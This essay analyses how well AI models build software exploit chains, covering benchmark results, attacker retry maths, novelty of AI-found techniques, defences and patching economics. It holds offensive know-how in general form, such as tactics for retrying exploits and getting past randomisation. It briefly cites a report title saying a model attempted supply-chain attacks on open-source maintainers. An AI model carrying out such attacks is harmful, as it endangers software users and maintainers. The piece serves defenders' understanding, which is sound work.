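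On ExploitBench, too, different sets of runs mostly succeeded on the same flaws. Mythos Preview exploited 18 of the 41 flaws with three ordinary runs at each, and 16 with three runs that included automatic encouragement. If the two sets of results had been independent, together they would have covered about 27 flaws, but Cheng and colleagues report 21.

Switching to another model helps a little more. On ExploitGym, adding GPT-5.5's successes to Mythos Preview's raises the total from 157 flaws to 186. The models' successes overlap because some flaws are easier to exploit than others. Wang and colleagues found that both models exploited 91 of the flaws, while independent results would have produced an overlap of about 21.

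This is not a serious problem for an attacker who can choose among many flaws, because after a few failures on one they can move on to the next, having lost only money. It matters more to someone who needs an exploit for one particular flaw.

### Retrying on a live target

On a live target, a failure can also end the campaign. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d the chance that a failed attempt ends the campaign, for example because defenders notice it and block the attacker. An attacker who keeps going until one of these things happens will succeed with probability:

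P = p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))

Each attempt succeeds with probability p. With probability (1 − p)(1 − d), it fails without ending the campaign, and the attacker can try again with the same chance P of eventual success. So P = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)P, and solving for P gives the formula.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Failures end the campaign 20% of the time | Failures end the campaign 80% of the time |
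| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 68% | 35% |
| 90% | 98% | 92% |

Repeated attempts more than double the weak exploit's chances against inattentive defenders but add only five percentage points against alert ones. The reliable exploit does well in both cases because it rarely needs a second attempt.

A success rate of 30 per cent is realistic for some attacks by recent models. In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step simulated network attack in three of ten attempts. A newer version completed it in six of ten in May, and also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). If each attempt had a 60 per cent chance of success, the chance of eventual success against the alert defenders in the table would be 65 per cent.

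That probably overestimates the model. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* points out that AISI's simulation did not penalise setting off alerts. A run that eventually succeeded may have included mistakes that would have ended a real attack. Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate, since three successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

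ExploitGym has a similar limitation, because the model can reset its target to a clean state at any time. Some of the exploits that still worked with defences on relied partly on guessing a piece of a randomised address. The model can reset and try again after a wrong guess, but on someone else's computer a wrong guess may cause a crash, and the attacker can't make the victim open the page again.

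### Many victims or one

A criminal who attacks thousands of people doesn't need to succeed against any particular one of them. If 10,000 machines lack a published fix, an exploit that works 30 per cent of the time will take over about 3,000 of them. A more reliable exploit would take over more, but this one may already be profitable.

Repeated attempts work best with N-days, because the vendor already knows about the flaw. With a zero-day, every failure risks revealing the flaw and ending the campaign. Suppose each failure has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading the vendor to the flaw, and that a fix then ends the campaign at once. An exploit that works 30 per cent of the time would take over about 430 machines, on average, before that happened, while one that works 90 per cent of the time would take over about 9,000, or 21 times as many.

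Repeated attempts suit spies who want one official's phone much less well, because they have nobody else to try and a failed attempt may both warn the target and expose the flaw. They therefore have reason to use good exploits rarely. In 2015, the emails of Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to governments, leaked along with some of its exploits. Kymberlee Price of the security firm Bugcrowd said in eWEEK's *Hacking Team Leak Could Lead to Policies Curtailing Security Research* that attackers were now using those exploits extensively, after only limited use before the leak. According to eWEEK, the use of an exploit for popular software can rise as much as 100,000-fold after the exploit is publicly released.

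Cheap AI-built exploits could make spies less cautious, since losing one flaw matters less to someone who has many others. Hacking Team negotiated a price of $95,000 for a single Windows privilege escalation exploit around the end of 2013, while OpenAI's 948 Linux privilege escalation exploits cost an average of $1,279 each in November 2026. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the $95,000 included exclusive rights and a two-week testing period, while OpenAI's figure covers only the run that produced the exploits. Even with many exploits, spies would still have to deal with targets who have become suspicious.

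### What buyers and bounty programmes require

The leaked emails also show that at least one buyer checked its purchases carefully. Hacking Team spent three days testing its first exploit from a Russian freelancer to make sure it worked reliably on the advertised targets (Tsyrklevich, *Hacking Team*, 2015). It then paid in instalments, on condition that the flaw remained unpatched. When a software vendor patched the flaw behind another of his exploits within a month of the sale, the freelancer supplied a replacement for free.

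Buyers did not always expect perfect reliability. One broker's catalogue listed an Adobe Flash Player exploit that also escaped the sandbox, with a reliability of about 80 per cent. But an exploit could work well on one system and not at all on another. Hacking Team paid $80,500 for an Adobe Reader exploit after finding in tests that it failed on 64-bit Windows 8.1, which was not in the specification. The developer offered to add support for that version for another $30,000.

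Google's bounty programmes set explicit thresholds:

- **V8:** the exploit had to work at least 80 per cent of the time and take less than five minutes on average, according to Help Net Security's *Exploit writers invited to probe Chrome’s V8 engine, Google Cloud’s KVM*, which described the 2023 rules.
- **Linux kernel:** Google added a $10,000 bonus to a base reward of $21,337 if the exploit worked in at least 90 per cent of runs.
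- **Linux kernel with experimental defences:** the exploit had to work at least 70 per cent of the time to qualify at all.

These thresholds are well above the 30 per cent in the example but well short of certainty. They apply to machines that Google has set up and identified in advance, so an exploit can meet them without working on a wide range of real computers.

### Can models make exploits reliable?

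The best-known example of a model improving reliability is Mythos Preview's near-deterministic exploit for a V8 flaw whose public exploits depended on chance. Seunghyun Lee had once dismissed the approach it used as too complex, but Cheng and colleagues quote Lee as writing that the model carried it out "cleanly and flawlessly". Nothing public described the technique for that exploit. The model removed most of the element of chance by making a harder design work, rather than by tuning a known exploit to fail less often.

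Lee was more restrained overall. After reading the model's transcripts, he compared it to a "fairly competent" browser security researcher, The Decoder reports in *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*. His co-author, David Brumley, wrote for Bugcrowd that the model was comparable to a well-trained specialist but not yet as good as the best. Bugcrowd sells training environments for AI models, so it benefits from interest in their hacking skills.

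Most of ExploitBench's results are weaker evidence of reliability. An exploit that works half the time would pass all three randomised rounds in about one submission in eight. Because submissions are unlimited, a model could get credit for such an exploit by resubmitting it. ExploitBench also does not test exploits when the software version is uncertain or memory is in an unexpected state.

Calif's Chrome chain is better evidence of ordinary tuning. Claude and Codex arranged the memory with little guidance, and the chain went from failing too often to working almost every time. Calif says its researchers could have done the job themselves but preferred to spend their time elsewhere. However, the team chose the software that all the test machines ran.

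Models are well suited to tuning an exploit because a program can measure how reliably it works. If an exploit works 29 times in a row under the same conditions, an attacker can be 95 per cent confident that it works at least 90 per cent of the time. With Google's limit of five minutes a run, those 29 runs take less than two and a half hours on one machine. The model can then change the exploit and test it again. Repeated attempts in the laboratory can therefore produce the reliability that an attacker needs on a live target.

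This process only removes failures that occur on the test machines. An attacker who wants an exploit to work on twenty versions of Windows must set up all twenty and know which other differences matter, such as security software or unusual hardware. There are few public measurements of how AI-written exploits perform across many machines and versions. Mythos Preview did write the first working x86-64 exploit for another V8 flaw, x86-64 being the type of processor in most PCs. Brumley says that the people who originally reported the flaw had not managed this. If models can generally adapt exploits to new systems this well, the work that Hacking Team's supplier priced at $30,000 could become much cheaper.

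On reliability, the evidence so far supports the view that AI will reduce the need for specialists, at least for software that attackers can install and test. The case for specialists is stronger when the attacker has no matching copy. Heelan's warning about actions that permanently end a search applies there, and the attacker also cannot measure p beforehand, so they may not learn that an exploit is unreliable until it fails on the target machine.

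## Must AI invent new exploitation techniques, or is applying known ones enough?

Practising on a copy of the target only helps if some technique can get past the target's defences. Models learned most of their techniques from people, and defenders keep blocking them. If models can only reuse published work, attackers will still depend on people to invent new techniques, even if they never work with those people directly.

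### Three levels of novelty

People call an exploit "new" in three different senses:

- **A new combination** joins known steps in a way that nobody has joined them before.
- **A one-off technique** gets around an obstacle that one particular flaw presents, and may be useless for any other.
- **A general method** defeats a defence across many flaws.

New combinations are common, since any exploit for a previously unknown flaw is one, but they can still be hard to build. *PrimSynth* (2026) describes a system that extracts primitives from Linux kernel flaws and combines them in under 75 seconds. One reason the paper gives for the system is that language-model agents produce unstable results without formal guidance on how primitives fit together.

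General methods are rarer and matter more. *System Register Hijacking*, a paper on attacking the Linux kernel, notes that they can make previously unexploitable flaws exploitable. One example is *RetSpill*, which researchers at Arizona State University and elsewhere developed after newer kernel defences had forced attackers to use complicated and unreliable workarounds. *RetSpill* gave attackers a simpler way to gain administrator rights.

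### The case that AI still waits for human inventors

Sceptics argue that models rely on techniques people have published, so a good new defence stops them until a person finds and publishes the next method. Payer, who thinks AI will make exploits cheap, says in *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* that agents learned from competition write-ups, research papers and conference talks. New defences make some of that material obsolete, and people have then found new ways to bypass the defences. *System Register Hijacking* lists four well-known ones for the Linux kernel.

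*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (October 2026) describes a similar case. An agent trying to exploit a Linux kernel flaw tried two publicly known techniques that could not work, because the kernel kept the objects they relied on in a different part of memory from the one the flaw affected. A trained expert would have ruled both out at the start, but the agent had to run into errors first. After the researchers explained the memory layout and suggested another object, the agent began moving towards a working exploit. The exploit later won in kernelCTF, Google's reward programme for Linux kernel exploits.

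But the expert in this case did not invent anything. The agent did not know which published techniques still worked, and a model could learn that by reading the kernel's source code or testing more systematically. The researchers' Linux work used Claude Opus 4.6, which was well behind the best models by October. Their conclusion that exploiting complex flaws in a hardened kernel still requires human expertise at critical steps may not hold for that model's successors.

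Weak performance on Windows might also support the sceptics. In *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026), the best pairing of agent and model solved 14 of 25 Linux tasks but only one of 20 Windows tasks when it had no example input to start from. Agents typically reached the flaw and caused a crash, then failed to build the primitive that the task required. This gap could arise because models depend on published work and Windows techniques are less thoroughly documented in public, or because models need source code. The second explanation fits Anthropic's June tests, in which Mythos Preview built Windows exploits from reconstructed source code.

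The supply of published techniques may be shrinking too. Calif says researchers have published less original work since the early V8 exploits of 2017 and 2018, because the work is worth more if they keep it private. Much of what appears at conferences is already out of date, so a model that learns only from public sources would be learning old methods.

### What human exploit developers actually do

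The QuickJS exploits in Heelan's experiment support the sceptics in one respect, since they relied on known gaps in protections rather than breaking any of them in a new, general way. Heelan replies that human exploit developers rarely find such breaks either.

This reply is strong if the question is whether an attacker still has to hire an exploit developer, because most exploit developers would fail a test that required them to invent a general method. It is weaker if the question is whether the field still needs people. A few inventors supply techniques to everyone else, including the models, so AI could replace most exploit developers and still depend on those few.

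Heelan's results may also include a new technique. GPT-5.2's approach to his hardest scenario was new to him, and he could not find it described online, but he said he wouldn't be surprised if professional exploit developers and competition players already knew it.

### The evidence for invention

The largest claim comes from OpenAI's automated search of the Linux kernel, which produced 948 exploits for $1.2 million. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) names the model as GPT-6 Cyber and quotes an Axios report that, according to OpenAI, at least ten of the techniques it used were previously unknown.

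According to Radar Digital, OpenAI examined a sample of 166 exploits and found at least ten techniques that were unknown even to the outside experts it consulted. This is a reasonable check, but its value depends on which experts OpenAI asked and how much unpublished work they had seen, so "previously unknown" slightly overstates what OpenAI established.

OpenAI withheld the technical details for security reasons, so outsiders know only roughly what the techniques do. *$1279 за каждый root. OpenAI натравила ИИ на ядро Linux* (Antipov, 2026) reports that they include ways to place objects in kernel memory and to alter data to gain privileges. Techniques of both kinds can often be reused on other flaws, so some of the ten may be reusable. The exploits also had to work against current defences. *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) mentions address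 randomisation and a processor feature that stops the kernel from running an ordinary program's code. But no public evidence shows that any of the ten defeats a whole defence, as a general method would.

The sample size leaves some doubt about which model invented the new techniques. Radar Digital also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 distinct Linux flaws in an earlier run, in July, the same number as in OpenAI's sample. The match may be a coincidence. If OpenAI examined the July exploits, the new techniques came from a model that was already on sale, and GPT-6 Cyber may have devised others that nobody has counted.

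The claim would be easier to judge if we also knew how many of the 166 exploits used a new technique, since one exploit can use several techniques and several exploits can share one. It would also help to know whether those exploits needed a new technique. A model may devise an unfamiliar method because every known one fails, or because it has overlooked a known one that would have worked. Only the first case would show that invention let the model exploit something it otherwise couldn't.

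An exploit can also seem inventive because people wrongly assume it used the flaw the model was assigned. Antipov reports that in one of OpenAI's early runs, 20 of 200 successful attacks gained administrator rights through a different flaw from the one assigned. OpenAI tightened its checks after discovering this.

*Aftershock* (November 2026), a study of AI-written exploits for Android, is easier to check. It sorts the exploits by overall strategy, techniques and reliability measures, then separates established approaches from those that appear to be new. It gives concrete examples of the apparently new ones, so other specialists can dispute them. Android is also a good test of invention because its tighter restrictions rule out many of the usual Linux techniques. The agents still managed to use memory flaws to gain higher privileges with the production defences on. Some of their methods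 were already established, so the study is evidence of skilful reuse as well as invention.

Calif's Chrome project is weaker evidence because people supplied most of the ideas. Calif says it used a novel technique to take over Chrome's graphics process on Linux, where the mitigations are harder to defeat than on Windows, but the technique counts as a model's invention only if Calif credits a model with it. The mathematical lemma that Claude suggested was an old result, and using it there was a new combination that drew on knowledge from outside the field.

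None of this yet fulfills depthfirst's forecast of new classes of attack, because a better way to exploit kernel memory errors still belongs to an existing class.

### How can anyone tell that a technique is new?

A technique can be new to the public, new to experts or new to the model that produced it. Searching the published literature is a fair test of whether it is new to the public. To find out whether it is new to experts, researchers have to ask them, and they may not want to reveal what they know. Nobody outside an AI company can properly test whether it is new to the model, because companies don't disclose their full training data.

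Experts may keep much of what they know to themselves, as an incident in May shows. According to *Patch the Planet* (2026), OpenAI found a Firefox flaw with GPT-5.5 during safety tests, and Mozilla fixed it two days before the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin. Five of the six registered Firefox entries then withdrew, presumably because several teams had independently built their exploits on that flaw. If several teams knew of the same flaw without disclosing it, experts may also know the same undisclosed techniques, which stay useful for longer than flaws do.

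The important comparison is between a technique and what the model had read. Who found the technique first matters less, and private knowledge makes that hard to establish. If a model works out a technique that a spy agency has used for years, the agency has a better claim to the invention, but the model still did not need a human to invent it. Mythos Preview's near-deterministic V8 exploit is one such case, because two experts had already discussed its approach in private.

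Anthropic moved to testing its models on zero-days partly because a model that exploits a known flaw may only be reproducing a memorized solution. A model can't have memorized an exploit for an unknown flaw, but it could still be applying a technique it learned from exploits for quite different flaws.

A stricter test would use a defence that appeared after the model's training ended. Researchers could give the model flaws that are exploitable without the defence, switch the defence on, block internet access and see whether the model finds a way round it. A method that depends on the details of the new defence could not have come from the training data, though it might still resemble an older method, as most human inventions do.

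Outsiders could also judge novelty through kernelCTF, which, according to *System Register Hijacking*, rewards researchers for novel uses of exploitation techniques rather than for the flaws themselves. But publishing a technique to prove it is new also lets attackers and the next generation of models learn it. Calif acknowledges the uncertainty by describing one step of another exploit, a virtual machine escape, as novel "as far as we can tell".

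### If models can only recombine

Even if every apparent invention so far turns out to have been in the training data, known techniques would still have been enough to do a lot of damage in 2026. OpenAI's exploits worked on a standard Linux distribution that the company had not deliberately weakened. Kernel developers had from July to October to fix flaws and improve security, yet the number of flaws exploited rose from 166 to 948, and the cost of each fell from about $3,100 to $1,279. The newer model probably explains most of this, but the improvements to Linux clearly still left opportunities for attack.

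Old patterns also help find flaws. The security firm Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, built a system that extracts patterns from past vulnerabilities and searches other programs for similar flaws. The firm's engineers found the models especially effective at this.

How long a fixed stock of techniques would last depends on how quickly defences retire them and how many flaws an attacker can choose from. Take an attacker who knows 30 techniques, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of suiting a given flaw. The chance that at least one suits it is:

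1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96 per cent

If new defences block a fifth of the remaining techniques each year, about 15 are left after three years, and the chance of being able to exploit any given flaw falls to 79 per cent. After six years, eight are left and the chance is 57 per cent. Even then, an attacker with five flaws would have a 98.5 per cent chance of being able to exploit at least one. These numbers are invented, so they can't be used to predict a date, but they show why gradual hardening may do little to stop a model that finds flaws easily.

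Having more flaws doesn't help against a defence that blocks every known technique. V8's inner sandbox came close to doing this in 2024, but people found another way out that year. By April 2026, Opus 4.6 could use an already disclosed escape in Hacktron's Chrome exploit.

That two-year gap is a poor guide to the length of the next one, because models in 2024 could not have built the exploit even with a published escape. A capable model that can only recombine known techniques could not build an exploit until someone disclosed a working method, but it might then need only as long as it took to read about it. If the inventors kept the method private, the delay could last years, and during that time only attackers who employed them or could afford to buy from them would be able to exploit the target.

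## Will stronger software defences outpace AI?

A defence that blocks every known technique stops a model that can only reuse published work. Most defences only make a chain longer, less reliable or more tedious to build, so their value depends partly on how much effort the extra work takes, and much of it now takes little effort with AI. But software makers can also use AI to find and fix the flaws that chains depend on.

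### What each defence does to a chain

Five kinds of defence matter most:

- **Memory-safe languages**, such as Rust, remove a class of flaw. In C and C++, the languages of most browsers and operating systems, a program can write past the end of a buffer or use memory it has already given up. Rust prevents both unless the programmer deliberately steps outside its rules.
- **Memory tagging** catches misuse as it happens. An Arm processor with this feature gives each 16-byte block of memory a four-bit tag, and a program can use the block only through a pointer with the same tag. A mismatch can stop the program at once.
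- **Sandboxes** add stages, since the attacker needs a way out of each one.
- **Randomised layouts** force the attacker to guess an address or find another flaw that reveals it.
- **Attack surface reduction** removes code that an attacker could reach. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Self-Protection* calls this the most fundamental defence against exploits.

A defence that is only a nuisance in the laboratory can be a serious obstacle on a victim's machine. A four-bit tag has 16 possible values, so a random guess is wrong 15 times in 16. An attacker can keep guessing on their own phone, but a wrong guess on the victim's phone crashes the program. Practice helps only if the attacker finds a way to learn the tag or avoid needing it. In 2024, researchers found a way to leak tags on a Google Pixel 8 using side effects of the processor's speculative execution (work it does in advance in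 case it is needed).

### Tedious work and hard barriers

Carlini and colleagues distinguish defences that add friction from those that impose hard barriers. They expect friction to lose much of its value, because models running at large scale get through tedious steps quickly. Payer goes further in *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, calling friction-based defences useless against agents.

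Mythos Preview's attack on FreeBSD is a good example of a model getting past a tedious obstacle. The flaw left room for only 200 bytes of the attacker's data, and the attack needed more than 1,000, so the model split it across six messages. This sort of obstacle used to take up a specialist's time, though nobody had designed it as a defence. The attack is much weaker evidence about whether models can get past hard barriers, because two of the usual ones were missing. FreeBSD did not randomise the kernel's position in memory, and a compiler setting had left the vulnerable buffer without an overflow check.

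On Linux, where randomisation was on, Mythos Preview needed more flaws. It built nearly a dozen exploits by chaining two, three or sometimes four vulnerabilities, typically using one to learn the memory layout and another to alter memory. Carlini and colleagues count randomisation as a hard barrier, but it is hard only while leaks are scarce. OpenAI's October run against the Linux kernel produced 291 demonstrations of information leaks alongside its root exploits, Radar Digital reports. Some of these leaks may not reveal the layout, but an attacker with many leaks can treat randomisation as one more step in the chain. Mythos Preview also found a place where the kernel reveals one of its own addresses by design.

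Barriers that separate whole systems have held up better. In the spring of 2026, a Linux flaw called Copy Fail let any logged-in user become an administrator on almost every distribution released since 2017. Bugcrowd rated the risk highest for servers that run many customers' programs on one kernel. Services such as Firecracker and gVisor were unaffected because they don't share the host's kernel with the programs they confine.

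Even containers, which share a kernel, can stop an attack if other restrictions surround them. Red Hat's *Fragnesia and friends* describes using a related flaw to become an administrator inside a container almost immediately, then trying and failing to reach the host machine. That was one person's attempt on one product. Four major Linux privilege escalations of the same general type appeared within about two weeks, so an attacker who fails with one may succeed with another.

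Removing unused code would have helped against some of these, because even a skilled model cannot exploit code it cannot reach. A participant in a May discussion hosted by Openwall (2026) pointed out that Linux distributions install most kernel modules by default and load them automatically, which exposes people to flaws in features they never use. Moving one networking feature into an optional package would have made three recent root exploits much less damaging. Similarly, two exploits that Carlini and colleagues published in detail needed a permission that most hardened machines withhold.

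### ExploitGym with the defences on

The best controlled evidence comes from ExploitGym. Wang and colleagues reran every task that a model had solved with the defences off, this time with them on. Ordinary programs, V8 and the kernel all had address randomisation. Ordinary programs also had a hidden value that reveals some overflows, V8 had its inner sandbox, and the kernel had limits on a feature that gives ordinary users access to more kernel code.

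| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total | Share that still worked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 | 6% |
| Four weaker models together | 30 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 38 → 0 | 0% |

The defences stopped about four in five of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but they stopped a smaller share of those by stronger models. If that pattern continues, the same defences will protect less against each new generation of models.

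Mythos Preview's drop from 157 solved tasks to 45 somewhat exaggerates the effect of the defences. Wang and colleagues reran only the tasks the models had solved the first time, and some of those would have failed on a second run anyway. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview typically succeeded in two of three runs at the flaws it could exploit. If it were equally consistent on ExploitGym, it would have solved about 105 of the 157 tasks again with the defences still off, and 45 is 43 per cent of that. The rerun also left out tasks the models had failed with the defences off, so 45 is a minimum.

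The results are consistent with Payer's claim but don't prove it. Agents got past randomisation partly by overwriting only the predictable part of an address and guessing the rest, which is tedious work that suits a machine. They escaped V8's inner sandbox using published methods. On ExploitBench, that sandbox stopped most models because they could not apply the known escapes, but it only added a step for Mythos Preview. Wang and colleagues report results with the defences switched on together, so their data don't show which defence reduced the success rate. A clearer test would switch on one defence at a time and give the model more hours. If a defence only adds tedium, the success rate should recover with the extra time.

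GPT-6 Astra solved more than twice as many challenges as GPT-5.6 Sol in Irregular's tests on current software and devices, which suggests that AI is making steady progress against complete sets of defences.

OpenAI's own browser test of Astra is harder to interpret because investigators later found that the build lacked some of the defences in the released browser. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, human experts supervised safety and checked the findings but were not allowed to suggest ideas or direct the search. Astra had source code, standard tools and up to 64 sub-agents. It found several zero-days and built a chain that ran code outside the sandbox, first succeeding after 29 hours. The test is strong evidence that Astra can work without expert direction, but it doesn't show how long Astra would need against a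 fully protected browser.

### How much code is memory-safe?

Android has the clearest record of improvement. Google reported in November 2025 that memory-safety flaws made up less than 20 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities that year, down from 76 per cent in 2019. It achieved this mostly by writing new code in Rust and not rewriting old code, whose flaws people gradually find and fix. Android had about five million lines of Rust by then.

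Other large programs have moved more slowly. Google has replaced several of Chrome's file parsers with Rust versions, including those for PNG images and web fonts. Microsoft had put about 36,000 lines of Rust into Windows' kernel graphics code by 2023. Linux developers agreed in December 2025 that Rust was no longer an experiment in the kernel. All three programs still consist mainly of C and C++. OpenAI counts more than 30 million lines of code in Linux alone.

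Carlini and colleagues suggest using AI to speed up the replacement of old systems. But Rust would not remove all memory errors, because some code has to handle raw memory. Mythos Preview found such an error in a virtual machine monitor, the program that keeps virtual computers apart, written in a memory-safe language. The error could let a malicious virtual machine write outside its own memory, but the model failed to turn it into a working exploit.

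Memory-safe languages also do little to prevent the V8 bugs that start most Chrome exploit chains. V8 translates JavaScript into machine code while a page runs, and a logic error in its optimiser can produce unsafe machine code even if the optimiser is written in a memory-safe language. Google built the inner sandbox largely for that reason.

### Apple's hardware protection

Apple introduced Memory Integrity Enforcement with the iPhone 17 in September 2025. It combines memory tagging with software that places different kinds of data in separate areas. Apple reported that its own attack researchers tried and failed to rebuild earlier exploit chains to get past it.

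That was before models could write browser exploits, and the public tests described so far don't show how well AI would do against it. ExploitGym doesn't cover iPhones or Android phones, and it doesn't turn on tagging. Anthropic's October attack on Safari read data from other websites without taking control of the device.

Attackers may also be able to avoid memory defences by exploiting logic errors. *Who needs permissions and the orange dot that never lit* (Tsytsarkin, 2026) describes a flaw that, until August 2026, let an iPhone app record from the microphone after the user had refused permission. Apple's audio service trusted the identity that the app claimed, so the app could pretend to be the service. On one version of the software, the orange dot that warns of recording stayed off. Memory tagging could not have caught the flaw, because it involved no misuse of memory. This single logic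 error gave the app access that a spy might otherwise have needed an exploit chain to get.

Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes another flaw of this sort, in the servers that handle requests to Apple's AI features. The flaw, a path traversal, let an attacker trick a program into using files outside the intended folder. Apple paid $150,000 for the report. As memory errors become rarer, attackers have more reason to look for mistakes like these. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could reliably spot many logic flaws, including ways to log in without a password.

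### Fixing flaws faster than attackers can use them

Defenders have an advantage against exploit chains because fixing one flaw can break the whole chain. If each flaw in a five-flaw chain has a 20 per cent chance of being fixed in a given month, and the attacker has no spare flaws, the chain has a 33 per cent chance of surviving the month. Mozilla's fix just before the Pwn2Own contest in May had this effect. Most of the Firefox teams withdrew, and nobody demonstrated a Firefox exploit there.

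Developers can also look for flaws before attackers see the code. OpenAI reported five exploitable V8 flaws to Google by June, and Google fixed three of them within days of their being added to the code. A flaw fixed that quickly is of little use to an attacker who needs months to build an exploit chain.

Vendors have also started releasing fixes sooner. Apple usually saves many of its fixes for larger updates, but around the end of June it released nearly 30 early because AI can quickly turn known flaws into exploits. SC Media's *Apple releases early security updates, citing AI-driven exploit acceleration* (2026) reports that four of them fixed flaws in Safari's page engine that people had found with AI tools. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Daybreak* (2026) that it was turning from finding flaws to automating the whole patching process.

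AI-written patches still have to wait for human review. Of the 948 Linux flaws that OpenAI exploited in October, 61 had fixes in the kernel by the end of the ten days of running and analysis, and another 43 had patches in preparation, according to Radar Digital. Those totals include work Linux developers did independently. OpenAI's system drafted a patch for every flaw, but the company's researchers review the results before sending them to maintainers, who then decide whether each patch is safe to include.

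The same delay appeared in April, when Carlini and colleagues wrote that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential vulnerabilities found by Mythos Preview, partly because professional reviewers checked each serious report first. The reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of 198 cases, which suggests that some of the checking could be lighter. But when Trail of Bits engineers used GPT-5.5-Cyber on 19 open-source projects, they had to filter out many false positives by hand, though they also found hundreds of security problems and got dozens of patches accepted.

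Without that filtering, AI can slow repairs. Researchers at the security firm Bynario told the Financial Times that a new Apple reporting policy had delayed their attempts to report dozens of vulnerabilities. TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* (2026) links the delays to the many worthless AI-generated reports and values one macOS exploit whose report was held up at $200,000.

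A fix also has to reach users. Apple corrected the microphone flaw in a test version of iOS on 10 August and in the public version a week later. During that week, anyone with the test version could have compared it with the earlier version to look for the flaw. Apps that bundle an old browser engine, as Discord did, leave users exposed for longer.

OpenAI argues in *The defender's window is closing* that defenders have a head start but will lose it if people have to handle every flaw. Its staff used its models to find and fix flaws across the company, which took more than 250 people. OpenAI sells the tools it recommends, but it is probably right about the limits of relying on people, because few organisations could spare that many staff.

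### What exploit costs can tell defenders

OpenAI's report on the Linux run, *A thousand fewer paths to root*, presents the cost of exploits as useful information for defenders. That cost reflects both how hard the remaining flaws are to find and how hard they are to exploit. Kernel developers could run the same search with and without a proposed defence. If the cost per exploit barely changes, the defence adds little protection against an attacker with a model of that strength.

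The price per exploit could also show whether fixes are making flaws scarcer. It more than halved between July and October, but OpenAI had also switched to a stronger model. Running July's model on October's kernel would separate the effect of the fixes from that of the stronger model. If each exploit now cost much more with July's model, the fixes would be working, even though a newer model could still find plenty of flaws.

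Low prices help defenders too. A company can buy a draft patch for the same amount an attacker would pay for an exploit, because OpenAI's average of $1,279 per flaw covers both, although it doesn't include the maintainer's time.

### Can proofs replace the search for flaws?

Formal verification lets developers of at least small programs avoid racing attackers to find flaws. They write a precise specification of what a program should do and a mathematical proof that the code does it. The best-known example is the seL4 kernel, which has about 8,700 lines of C. Its developers completed the main proof in 2009, after roughly 20 person-years of work on proofs and the tools for them.

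AI is well suited to reducing that cost because a program can check a proof, so a model can keep trying until one passes. AI is good at writing exploits for the same reason. But Linux is more than 3,000 times the size of seL4, and much of it changes constantly, so the sensible places to start are small components that everything else relies on, such as the code that enforces a sandbox.

A proof only shows that code meets its specification. If Apple's engineers had specified that the audio service should trust whatever identity an app supplied, the code could have been proved correct and still let the app record.

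### When each side wins

Defenders don't have to remove every flaw to stop a chain. They have to leave the attacker without a usable one at some stage. Suppose that a browser has three layers, that an attacker can find an average of three usable flaws in each, and that the number varies at random. The chance that at least one exists in every layer is:

(1 − e⁻³)³ ≈ 86 per cent

If defenders remove an average of one flaw from each layer, the chance falls only to 65 per cent. If they instead reduce one layer's average from 3 flaws to 0.3, the chance falls to 23 per cent, although they remove slightly fewer flaws in total. The numbers are invented, but the example is a reason to put the most effort into the smallest layer that every attack has to cross.

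Defenders are therefore likely to win where that layer is small, they remove its flaws faster than new code adds them, and fixes reach users before attackers can build and deliver an exploit. Scanning code before release with models at least as good as the attackers' also helps. Chrome comes close to meeting these conditions because Google controls the code and the updates, but XBOW's and Anthropic's exploit chains show that it had not met them by autumn 2026.

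Attackers are likely to win where each layer has enough flaws to replace any that a vendor fixes, where one logic error gives them what they want, or where nobody installs the updates. A stronger model can also shift the advantage to attackers, without any change in a product's code, by finding flaws that earlier models missed. OpenAI's October run showed that attackers who can already run programs on a Linux machine still have the advantage against its kernel.

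## Who gains if AI finds flaws cheaply but chaining still needs specialists?

How much an attacker gains from AI depends on which parts of the work it makes easier and who can do the rest. Suppose finding flaws takes 30 per cent of a specialist team's labour on an exploit chain, and AI eliminates that labour. The team still has to do the other 70 per cent, so its output rises to at most 1/0.7, or about 1.4, times its previous level. If AI instead cuts the labour needed for every part of the chain by 90 per cent, output rises tenfold.

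### The bottleneck calculation

If finding flaws takes a share s of the labour and AI makes it k times cheaper, output rises by a factor of:

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

The shares in this table are illustrative.

| Share of labour spent finding flaws | Output if finding costs a tenth as much | Output if finding is free |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 30% | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 60% | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
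| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |

Dolan-Gavitt estimated that building a Chrome exploit chain used to take 24 to 36 person-months. At that rate, a team of four could build between 1.3 and 2 chains a year. If finding flaws is 30 per cent of the work, eliminating that work would raise the team's output to between 1.9 and 2.9 chains a year. Cutting total labour by 90 per cent would raise it to between 13 and 20.

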